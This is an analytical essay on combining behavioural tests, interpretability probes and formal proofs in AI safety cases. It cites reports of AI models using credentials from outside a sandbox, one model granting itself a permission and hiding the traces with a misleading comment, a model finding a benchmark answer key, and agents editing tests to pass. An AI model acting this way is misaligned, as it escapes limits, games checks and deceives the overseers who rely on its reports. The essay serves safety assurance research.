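# Combining interpretability, behavioural evaluation and formal verification in AI safety assurance

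## The three methods and the ways their results can conflict

AI safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the technical evidence comes from three kinds of method. Behavioural evaluation gives a system inputs or tasks and scores what it does. Interpretability studies a model's internal computations. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system, or a mathematical model of it, meets a specification, a precise statement of the property to be proved. A computer usually checks each step of the proof.

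Safety engineers in older fields could rely on specifications more than AI developers can. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts aircraft and nuclear systems, which engineers build to a precise design, with large AI models, many of whose capabilities developers discover only after training. AI developers therefore collect whatever evidence they can get, and it does not always seem consistent.

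Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent, a language model that writes code, runs commands and reads the results. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which separate software controls which files and network addresses its commands can reach. Testers gave the agent 1,000 programming tasks and found no runs in which its code passed the tests it could see but failed a hidden set. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing each word), gave a high score for shortcut-taking on twelve of the same tasks. An engineer proved that the sandbox's access rules never let secret data reach an outside server. Whether the agent is safe to use depends on what each of these results covers.

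### Three kinds of result

The testers have a rate over sampled cases. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write down the quantity that one would like such a rate to estimate. Let $N(x)$ be the system's output on input $x$, $f(x)$ the correct output, and $O_p(x)$ the probability that $x$ comes up in actual use. The probability of failure on a random demand is then

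$$\sum_x \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\}\, O_p(x),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the 1,000 tasks are an independent random sample from real use, zero failures puts the failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence (solve $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$ for $p$). If the testers made the tasks up, the same arithmetic goes through, but it describes tasks like theirs.

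A real case has the same limit. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.2 model on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. These rates are useful for comparing the two models but not for predicting behaviour in ordinary coding sessions, because most of the scenarios had no solution except escape. Mythos 5.2 also said that it suspected a test more often than earlier models did. This evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) is another reason to doubt that the 3.1% rate would hold in ordinary sessions.

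Interpretability produces findings about a model's internal computation, and what a finding means depends on how the researchers connected it to something outside the model. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. The researchers had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, solve contest programming problems over up to three rounds of feedback, in some cases with permission to edit the test file. A second AI model then examined the final files for shortcuts such as altered tests or hard-coded answers. The researchers used its judgments to make two sets of labels. The first marked every attempted shortcut, while the second marked only successful exploits, where the code also passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. For example, an agent that deletes one failing test but then fails another visible test is marked only in the first set.

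They trained monitors on each set and measured how often a monitor scored a positive run higher than a negative run on the same problem, where chance is 0.5. When the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained on successful exploits scored 0.882 to 0.987 at detecting successful exploits, but only 0.133 to 0.650 at detecting attempts. Training on attempts raised the scores for detecting attempts to between 0.962 and 0.998. A report that a probe fired is therefore incomplete unless it states what the probe was trained to detect.

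A proof establishes that a property holds in every case, relative to a specification. One such property, "forbid trumps permit", comes from Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing rules about who may do what in an application. For every set of rules and every request, Cedar denies the request if any applicable rule forbids it. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, proved this about a compact model of Cedar, 1,673 lines written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Customers run a separate program of 15,693 lines, so the team ran both on millions of random inputs and compared the outputs. Work on the proofs turned up 4 bugs, and random testing turned up 21 more. The assurance that the shipped program obeys the theorem therefore rests partly on behavioural testing.

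Tether, a real system from Google DeepMind (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), closely resembles the imagined sandbox. It runs each of an agent's commands in a disposable layer over the file system, records the calls made to the operating system, and translates these into abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". A policy then allows or denies them. The team proved in Lean that seven properties of the policy hold for every starting state and every finite sequence of allowed actions. One is that data labelled "Secret" stays on local machines.

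The guarantee depends on the translation being faithful, a condition Sistla and colleagues call the semantic contract. It also assumes that the operating system kernel, tracing layer, network proxy and other components are sound, and it excludes attacks that break the kernel or escape the sandbox. It does not cover the language model, which they treat as untrusted. Similarly, the machine-checked theorems in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) cover the interpreter that calls a language model, but not the model itself. There is a practical reason for excluding the model. Bensalem and colleagues observed in 2023 that methods for proving properties of neural networks could handle only limited numbers of neurons or of varying inputs, and thought them unlikely to scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons.

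### Claims and the arguments behind them

Engineers who need to combine such results often write an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A common format has three elements, which Lee and colleagues define roughly as follows. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report or a proof. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

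Behavioural evidence dominates in practice. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and classified about forty as drawing explicitly on empirical evidence, about fourteen on formal methods and only six on "mechanistic" evidence, which includes interpretability. They also found that authors often don't state what would count as acceptable or how good the evidence has to be.

An argument leg is one line of evidence and reasoning for a claim, which could be offered without the others. An absence claim is a claim that a system lacks some property, such as a hidden objective. Both appear in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where one of the main claims is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment (seriously wrong aims, across many situations, that nobody has noticed) is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes that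 Anthropic designed to go wrong, the training of the current models, and an assessment of the models' alignment. Each supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they are meant to justify "very unlikely", which they can do only if they are not all liable to the same mistake.

A claim that a system has no flaw of some kind is easy to confuse with a report that a search found none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", a jailbreak being an input that gets past a model's safeguards. Concluding from this that no such jailbreak exists requires a further argument that the search would probably have found one. Feakins and colleagues complain that developers' safety cases rely too much on inferring that a system is safe because nobody found a problem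 at release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that flight tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

### Contradiction, scope, overlap and gap

This vocabulary makes the results on the coding agent less confusing. The middle column of the table below gives the summaries that would circulate around the company, and the right-hand column gives the claims the evidence supports.

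| Evidence | Summary | Claim written out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test suite | "The agent doesn't cheat." | On tasks like these 1,000, the agent successfully games the visible tests in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. |
| Probe reading | "The agent cheats." | On 12 of the 1,000 tasks, the activations resembled those from earlier runs with an attempted shortcut. |
| Proof | "The agent can't leak secrets." | If the sandbox interprets commands correctly and the components beneath it work, no sequence of allowed actions sends data with the label "Secret" to an outside server. |

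The first two summaries contradict each other, but the written-out claims are compatible, since an agent can attempt a shortcut and fail, in which case the testers don't count it. Many reported conflicts are similarly only apparent, because the claims differ in scope. Suppose a reviewer finds that a verified agent planted a back door in a source file it had permission to edit. The proof is still valid, because it concerned only the movement of secret data. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another involve behaviour that no formal monitor could judge, because judging it requires understanding the content of what the agent wrote.

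Writing out the claims sometimes narrows a conflict without removing it. The news site Transformer described one such case in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model inserted code that gave it a permission it should not have had, then removed the traces, with a comment that this was harmless tidying. Anthropic's researchers found that internal representations they associate with concealment were active at the time. This internal evidence is compatible with the record of the edits. It conflicts only with the model's comment, which also bears on why the model removed the traces.

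Two results contradict each other only if they concern the same property of the same system under the same conditions. Suppose the company has reviewers search the final files of the twelve flagged runs for the kind of attempted shortcut the probe was trained to detect, and they find none. Then either the probe or the reviewers are wrong about those runs, and it could be the reviewers. When Jiang and colleagues had a second AI model check the labels a first had given to some 107,000 runs, the two agreed on 95.9% of them, so they disagreed on several thousand despite having the same kind of evidence. Or suppose the contents of a secret file turn up on an outside server, and the logs are authentic. Then the assurance case is wrong to claim that *this sandbox* keeps secrets in, though the theorem may still hold, because a false assumption would explain the leak.

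Overlap is a different problem, because it can exist even when every result agrees. The company's testers spent a week trying to get the agent to read a credentials file and failed. The engineer has a proof that the rules deny every such read. Both groups regard the question as theirs to answer. This causes no conflict until an update to the sandbox, after which the proof still checks but one test fails. Some organisations would want a precedence rule, which is fixed before any conflict arises and determines which method's result prevails. The framework of Bensalem and colleagues instead sets an order of work, in which engineers first search for failures and for explanations at odds with human perception, and attempt formal verification only if neither search finds an error. It leaves open what to do if a proof and a later test disagree.

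There can also be gaps, where no method covers the property. The agent might write a subtle flaw in a file that the access rules allow it to change. If the hidden tests never exercise that flaw and the probe's training data contained none of its kind, all three results come back clean and the flaw ships. Some of these gaps may close only with use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic evaluations of AI agents' reliability as limited and unstandardised, and notes that certain problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in the real world.

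Proofs and tests can also both miss a problem when the property they check is poorly chosen. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on which more than 100 scientists and officials gave feedback, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof about data labelled "Secret" does not protect a credentials file that nobody thought to label, and more tests against the same list of secret files would not reveal the omission.

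Some apparent conflicts disappear once the scope of each result is taken into account, but people disagree about how to resolve the rest and how to divide the work among the methods. Some would give priority to a valid proof, because it covers every case within its specification, while testers can run only some of them. Others would give priority to observed behaviour, because it comes from the system itself, while applying a proof or a probe reading to the system depends on assumptions. Advocates of domain separation would assign each method the kinds of claim it can support, so that two methods rarely address the same claim. Advocates of adjudication would not rank the methods in advance, and would settle each conflict inside the assurance case by examining the particular evidence and every specific reason to doubt it.

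## The case for letting proof take precedence

Testers learn only about the inputs they try, and an attacker can choose any of the others. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that this makes testing inadequate for the most dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A saboteur could also plant a back door that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. Good test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene probably fails less than once per million miles, but only until other drivers get used to such cars and start cutting in front of them.

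Interpretability doesn't obviously help, because someone has to decide what an internal finding means, as HACKTRACE showed. Dalrymple and colleagues encounter the same difficulty when they consider requiring an AI never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful. To check this, engineers would need to extract the system's beliefs reliably, which is difficult for a black box.

A valid proof has neither weakness, as long as its assumptions hold. It covers inputs nobody thought of, including those an attacker would pick. A theorem about all inputs holds whether or not the model recognises them as tests, so evaluation awareness no longer matters. If the theorem concerns only the sandbox, it holds whatever the model intends.

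Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but engineers with a better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison slightly overstates the case for proof, because bridge-builders gained a good theory of loads and materials, and a proof about an AI system is only as useful as the corresponding theory of that system and its surroundings.

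### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its environment. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, with either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

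The world model is needed because safety usually concerns outcomes. Without one, an engineer can prove that a car's controller brakes whenever its input has a certain form, but can't prove that the car avoids a cyclist, because that proof requires assumptions about brakes, road surfaces and cyclists.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lower levels | Middle levels | Top levels |
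|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained black-box simulator (0–1) | Causal models, at first machine-learned and tested against human-made ones (2), then fully audited by experts (3) | A model proved to be a sound abstraction of physics (4), or a property that holds in every possible world, so that no model is needed (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or ordinary language that an AI interprets (0–2) | Handwritten rules for limited properties (3), logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts (4), or AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties (6), or everything people might want (7) |
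| Verifier (0–10) | None, or tests, from ad hoc to automated (0–5) | Searches that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7) | Known coverage after a finite time (8), a bound that the true failure probability never exceeds, which includes full proofs (9), or such a proof in a form short enough for people to read (10) |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Testing ranks lower on the same scale, and at level 5 the testing tool also examines the system's internal states. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore treat tests and interpretability as weaker evidence that developers should keep collecting, in a "portfolio" with proof. They also mention that interpretability could be used more ambitiously, to extract a readable program from a network and prove properties of that program. They suspect that this will often be harder than writing a world model. For example, the rules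 of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

A high grade on one part doesn't make up for a low grade on another. A level 9 proof relative to a level 1 world model is a proof about a simulator that nobody understands. The paper gives a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification for $n$ steps. Then the policy will meet it in the real world with probability at least

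$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this comes to about 90%, which would be far too low for an aircraft. The value of $\epsilon$ presumably comes from observation, so the guarantee includes an empirical estimate even when the proof is flawless.

Human behaviour is especially hard to model. The paper suggests specifying a set of things a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and requiring safety for everything in the set. This is sound if the set is large enough, but a robot that must be safe whatever people do may not be allowed to do very much.

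### What engineers can prove in 2026

"We verified the AI" could mean that someone proved a property of the neural network, of the software around it, or of a particular output, and these proofs differ enormously in difficulty.

Proofs about networks are the hardest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how the leading tools did on standard problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Many of the problems involve proving local robustness, which means that the network's label for a given image doesn't change when the pixels vary slightly. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The vision transformers, which are much smaller than the related networks behind language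 models, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let only a single pixel vary, and a network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool solved all its problems. Qwen3-8B, the small language model in HACKTRACE, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer.

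Verification tools can run out of time even on modest networks. One contributor ran α,β-CROWN, the competition's eventual winner, on image classifiers trained for provable robustness. The classifier with the most timeouts labelled 85% of 10,000 test images correctly. The tool certified 60% of the images and reached its 1,000-second limit on 14%.

In the competition's language problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the results, for example to detect users asking whether they are talking to a machine. The tools avoid the size limit by verifying only the classifier. They try to prove that it gives the right answer everywhere in a box drawn around the numbers for known paraphrases. A proof doesn't cover paraphrases that the language model places outside the box.

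"Verified" also often means that a large, complicated program returned a favourable answer. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one for the winner. The competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately, though this is a long-term goal. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers. A favourable answer from these tools is good evidence, but it deserves less deference than a theorem accepted by a small proof checker.

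Proofs about the surrounding software are feasible now, as Cedar and Tether show. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, suggests going further by building software that checks every message and tool call from a model before it takes effect. Engineers would prove that no path bypasses the checks, but not that each check correctly recognises dangerous content. The call also suggests building a runtime for AI agents that provably confines an agent to the permissions it holds, even if an attacker has already taken over the agent.

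Engineers can also verify the model's output instead of the model itself. The model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the pair, so the size of the model no longer matters. The ARIA call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. When the model fails, the checker rejects its program, so failures make the system less useful but not less safe. This works well for code and perhaps for control plans, but it is much less clear what the checker would check in a letter of advice.

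### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has been trying to put this agenda into practice since mid-2024, at first with David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author, as programme director. His successor recounts the history in a revised thesis of May 2026 (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). The first plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

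The plan has changed. In November 2025 ARIA dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine-learning systems and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. By May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also cancelled the second phase of work on physical systems such as energy networks, though the first-phase projects continue.

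According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in funding and is spending £22 million of it on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals describes eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent red team to attack it, and one to review the results. Work is due to end in late 2027.

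ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI and international politics, and doesn't report that the mathematics failed. Still, the programme now aims mainly at proofs about software, and nobody has yet used it to demonstrate a general-purpose AI working behind a gatekeeper. ARIA also pays for a red team because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may leave out real attacks, and assumptions may fail in deployment.

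### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification used to take so much work that the case for it was mostly theoretical. According to the ARIA call, verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. AI is changing this quickly. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the Signal messaging app in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months.

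Metz describes in *Cyber Defence* how companies are applying to software the methods that OpenAI's system used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in less than a week. Such systems learn by trial and error to write proofs in Lean. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so developers can rely on a model's proof without trusting the model or reading the proof line by line.

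They do have to trust the checker. The ARIA call warns that AI systems searching for proofs will also find any loopholes in the programs that check those proofs, and lists a verified proof checker among its targets.

A more important difference between mathematics and software is that the rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries, and a famous open problem usually has an agreed statement, so only the proof is missing. For software, Metz notes, someone must first write down how it should behave, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* mentions a fusion laboratory where an AI prover rebuilt part of the reactor-control software in four hours from one research paper and a 254-word prompt. If the paper and prompt left out something the operators need,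 a proof that the software does what those documents describe wouldn't supply it.

As proving gets easier, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Developers will be tempted to let AI write the specifications as well. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in the Inc. Russia report that doing so can create a false sense of security. Their warning comes from within the field, as Klein was the lead author of the original seL4 verification.

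World models don't get easier to build at the same rate as proofs get easier to find. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation. A faster prover can work out the consequences of a toxicology model, but building that model still requires those observations.

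### Can anyone specify harm?

The main objection to giving proof priority is that nobody can write the specification that matters most. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, which the world model would have to contain. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Developers could substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a proxy that tracks harm in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy (Goodhart's law). Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because even unlimited data of most kinds would fit several different accounts of what people want.

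Bensalem and colleagues give a deeper reason for the difficulty, which is that developers turn to machine learning for functions they cannot program by hand, and they often cannot specify those functions either. Bensalem and colleagues also think a perfect learned model is unlikely for any real-world task, and propose aiming for statistical guarantees. Some of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lend some support to the objection. Its specification for a medical AI is that it should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, which is a desirable goal but far too vague for a verifier to use.

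Defenders reply that many useful systems don't need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. They add that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can say formally what it is to recognise a pedestrian in an image.

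This reply is right about narrow systems, as Cedar and Tether support, but it depends on keeping the task narrow. A synthesizer that refuses every sequence on a fixed list has a clear specification. The broader specification proposed elsewhere in the same paper brings back the original problem, because it covers any sequence that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and it needs a world model that relates molecular structure to disease.

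Two more general replies seem weaker. The first is that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't special to proof. That is true of training, but a panel of doctors can recognise a dangerous answer without a formal definition of danger, so behavioural evaluation can proceed without the definition that proof needs. The second is that any AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be right, but if the accurate model exists only inside the AI's weights, people can't audit it, and it belongs near the bottom of the paper's own scale.

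### The rule that survives

The objection rules out proof as the general standard for open-ended assistants. It still allows a narrower rule, that a checked proof that a system has a property takes precedence over other evidence about that property as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

Suppose a probe trained to detect plans to steal data gives a high score while the coding agent from the previous section is reading a file labelled "Secret". Under this rule, the company can still say that the file isn't going to an outside server. The probe reading could be a good reason to retire the model, but it doesn't count against the claim about the sandbox. The rule is most useful in cases like this, where the contrary evidence concerns what the model might be trying to do. A confirmed leak would mean that an assumption had failed, and the rule would no longer apply.

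Neither the rule nor the proof can show whether the assumptions hold. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong. They also recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state when switching it off would be dangerous, as in a moving car. The monitor observes behaviour, so even under this rule, those observations determine when the proof stops taking precedence.

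## The case for letting observed behaviour take precedence

Even a company that has formally verified its sandbox monitors what its agent does, because a leak would show that one of the proof's assumptions had failed. Some people would give observed behaviour this authority throughout a safety case. They argue that a safety claim is about what a system does, so a record of what it did should take precedence over a probe reading or a theorem about a simplified model of the system. In their view, an internal finding matters only if it predicts or explains behaviour.

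The way researchers build probes gives this view some support. The HACKTRACE monitors, for example, learned from labels based on the model's final files. If such a monitor flags a run and careful reviewers find no attempted shortcut in the files, the reviewers are more likely to be right, because they apply the standard that the monitor only approximates. This reasoning doesn't extend to a plan the model hasn't acted on yet, because such a plan would leave nothing in the files to review.

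The argument also has a gap, because a safety claim is about what the system will do in use, whereas testers know what it did in tests. Few people would dispute that a confirmed disaster in use outweighs a reassuring probe result. But giving a clean test the same weight requires a reason to think that the system behaves in use as it does in tests.

### What outsiders can check

Another argument for putting behaviour first is that outsiders can check behavioural evidence more easily. Outside researchers can usually query a deployed model but can rarely inspect its internals, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies as becoming less open about their data and model designs as competition grows. If internal evidence took precedence, a developer could answer any bad test result with a probe reading that nobody else could verify. In *The Evaluation Differential*,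 Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) rank behavioural evidence first partly because, they argue, a method centred on internal evidence would make independent audits depend on the laboratories' cooperation.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which lets auditors see only a system's outputs, and that AI systems suit such audits because auditors can query them repeatedly. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) point out that access to the weights allows stronger attacks and further training of the model, and that documents about its development help auditors to design better tests. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum access for an informative audit need not be enough for a rigorous one. But the first paper also describes black-box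 results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong if a model can recognise an audit.

The OpenAI study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives some idea of what outsiders can achieve. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had newer OpenAI models regenerate the final reply in each. The rates of bad behaviour in these replies were, on average, within about a factor of three of the rates in OpenAI's private records of real use. For six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four laboratories through their public interfaces. Any outside group could do the same, but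 it couldn't have measured the method's accuracy without OpenAI's private records.

The argument from access is a good reason to base outside audits on behaviour. It doesn't show that behavioural evidence is more accurate, and it would matter little to a regulator that could compel a laboratory to hand over the model.

### Measuring the gap between tests and use

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that tests can mislead and propose measuring by how much. One of their examples is an incident Anthropic reported in March 2026. Its Claude Opus 4.6 model was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it worked out from the questions' form that they came from a benchmark. It then found and used the answer key, so the score partly measured the model's ability to find answer keys.

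Suppose auditors want to know how often a coding agent cheats. They can present the same task in a test-like context, with the formatting of a typical benchmark, or in a context that resembles ordinary use, with a real user's phrasing and a full set of project files. Let $P_T$ be the average rate of cheating across test-like contexts and $P_D$ the average across deployment-like ones. The Evaluation Differential is

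$$\mathrm{ED} = P_T - P_D.$$

A negative differential means that the agent cheats more in use than in tests. Auditors must apply the same scoring rule in both settings, or a stricter grader in one could produce the difference. Each property has its own differential, so a model might have none for coding skill and a large one for deception. To compare properties measured on different scales, auditors can divide each differential by the typical spread of the scores.

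The definition doesn't require the model to be aware of anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, differed by 24 points on the institute's scale between inputs phrased as questions and those phrased in other ways. Whatever the cause, testing with only one kind of phrasing would give a misleading rate of sycophancy.

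A single averaged score can't reveal the differential. Suppose half the trials use test-like contexts and half use deployment-like ones. If one model cheats in every test-like trial and never in the others, while a second cheats half the time in both, both models average 0.5, but their differentials are 1 and 0. More trials wouldn't help, because both averages would stay at 0.5. Most benchmarks are even less informative, since all their trials are test-like and don't directly measure $P_D$. Auditors therefore have to run both conditions and report the results separately.

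### Which claims survive

Once auditors have estimated the differential, the claims they can still make depend on the form of the original claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four cases.

| Type | Typical claim | When it applies | What developers may still claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "The model can do this", or "the rate in use is no higher than in the test" | There is no differential, or it runs in the direction that supports the claim | The ability under the tested conditions, or the one-sided limit |
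| ED-degraded | "The model does this in 5% of real uses" | There is a differential that matters | A rough range or direction, but no single figure |
| ED-inverted | "The rate in use is below 10%" | The differential is large enough to push the rate in use past the limit | The test result only, with no claim about use |
| ED-undetermined | Any | Auditors can't estimate the differential | A weakened claim, with a statement of what evidence would settle it |

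It can be hard to tell which type applies. Claude Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% in the weakened sandbox is a safe upper limit for ordinary sessions only if the pressure of impossible tasks raised the rate at least as much as the model's suspicion of being tested lowered it. Nobody can tell from the rate alone whether it did.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate inversion with invented numbers. A model schemes, meaning that it covertly works against its developers' intentions, in 5% of test runs. The developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, so the differential is −20 points. Then

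$$P_D = P_T - \mathrm{ED} = 5\% - (-20\%) = 25\%.$$

The test appears to confirm the claim, but the claim is false. Any suppression of more than 5 points would make it false.

The arithmetic is trivial, but the −20 is hard to find. If auditors run the same tasks in realistic contexts, they observe the 25% directly and hardly need the formula. If they infer the differential from an experiment that suppresses the model's reasoning about being tested, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did with a real model, they must assume that real use resembles a test in which the model doesn't reason about being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that real use and tests differ in many other ways.

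### Layers of evidence and the TRACE audit

Auditors can draw on four kinds of evidence about the differential. The first is the difference in behaviour, measured through a model's public interface. The second is verbalised recognition, where the model says that it seems to be in a test. This is easy to spot, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and training can suppress such remarks. The third is latent recognition, which interpretability researchers find in the model's internal representations. The fourth is sensitivity to particular cues, which auditors investigate by changing one feature of the context at a time.

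Vishwarupe and colleagues put the behavioural difference first both because of outside access and because safety claims depend on what the model does. They accept that latent recognition may reveal more about the mechanism if the method is valid. But it shows only how the model represents its situation, and a model could represent its situation as a test and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere.

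Under this ordering, internal evidence can still be grounds for suspending a claim until a behavioural comparison settles it. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of test recognition in an evaluation of destructive coding, but did not report how the model behaved on the same tasks in realistic contexts. Vishwarupe and colleagues would suspend any claim about destructive behaviour in use until somebody compares the model's behaviour in the two settings.

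Their audit procedure, TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), starts with a claim and ends with a version of it that the evidence supports. For example, the initial claim might be that the coding agent games visible tests in fewer than 0.3% of real runs.

1. They write down the claim word for word, the property, the scoring rule, any numerical limit and the exact version of the model.
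2. They build test-like and deployment-like contexts, ask independent raters to tell them apart, and list the features that give the tests away. If they can't construct a defensible deployment-like context, they stop and classify the claim as ED-undetermined.
3. They gather whatever they can from the four layers and pick out the cues that might matter.
4. They replay the tasks in the deployment-like contexts and estimate the differential, with its uncertainty. Then they remove the suspected cues one at a time to see which of them change the result.
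5. They publish the original claim and the restricted claim side by side, with the reason for any restriction.

If raters can't tell the contexts apart, that is only limited evidence that the model can't, because it may detect features that people miss. Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied TRACE only to published incidents, which lacked the replay in step 4, and they say their next priority is a full audit with a frontier laboratory.

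### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose now that the tests are perfectly realistic. Testers still need a great many of them to rule out rare failures. By the same calculation that put the coding agent's failure rate below 0.3%, testers who want 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 need enough clean, independent trials that a system with that rate would have had at most a 1% chance of producing them:

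$$0.999^n \le 0.01, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4{,}603.$$

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a case where engineers used this calculation. A utility company wanted to show that a nuclear reactor's shutdown software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and the agreed test was 5,000 simulated demands with no failures. The target was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup system without software. Everyone involved accepted that the simulator produced a realistic mix of demands and that engineers could tell whether the software had handled each one correctly. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot cannot safely make either assumption.

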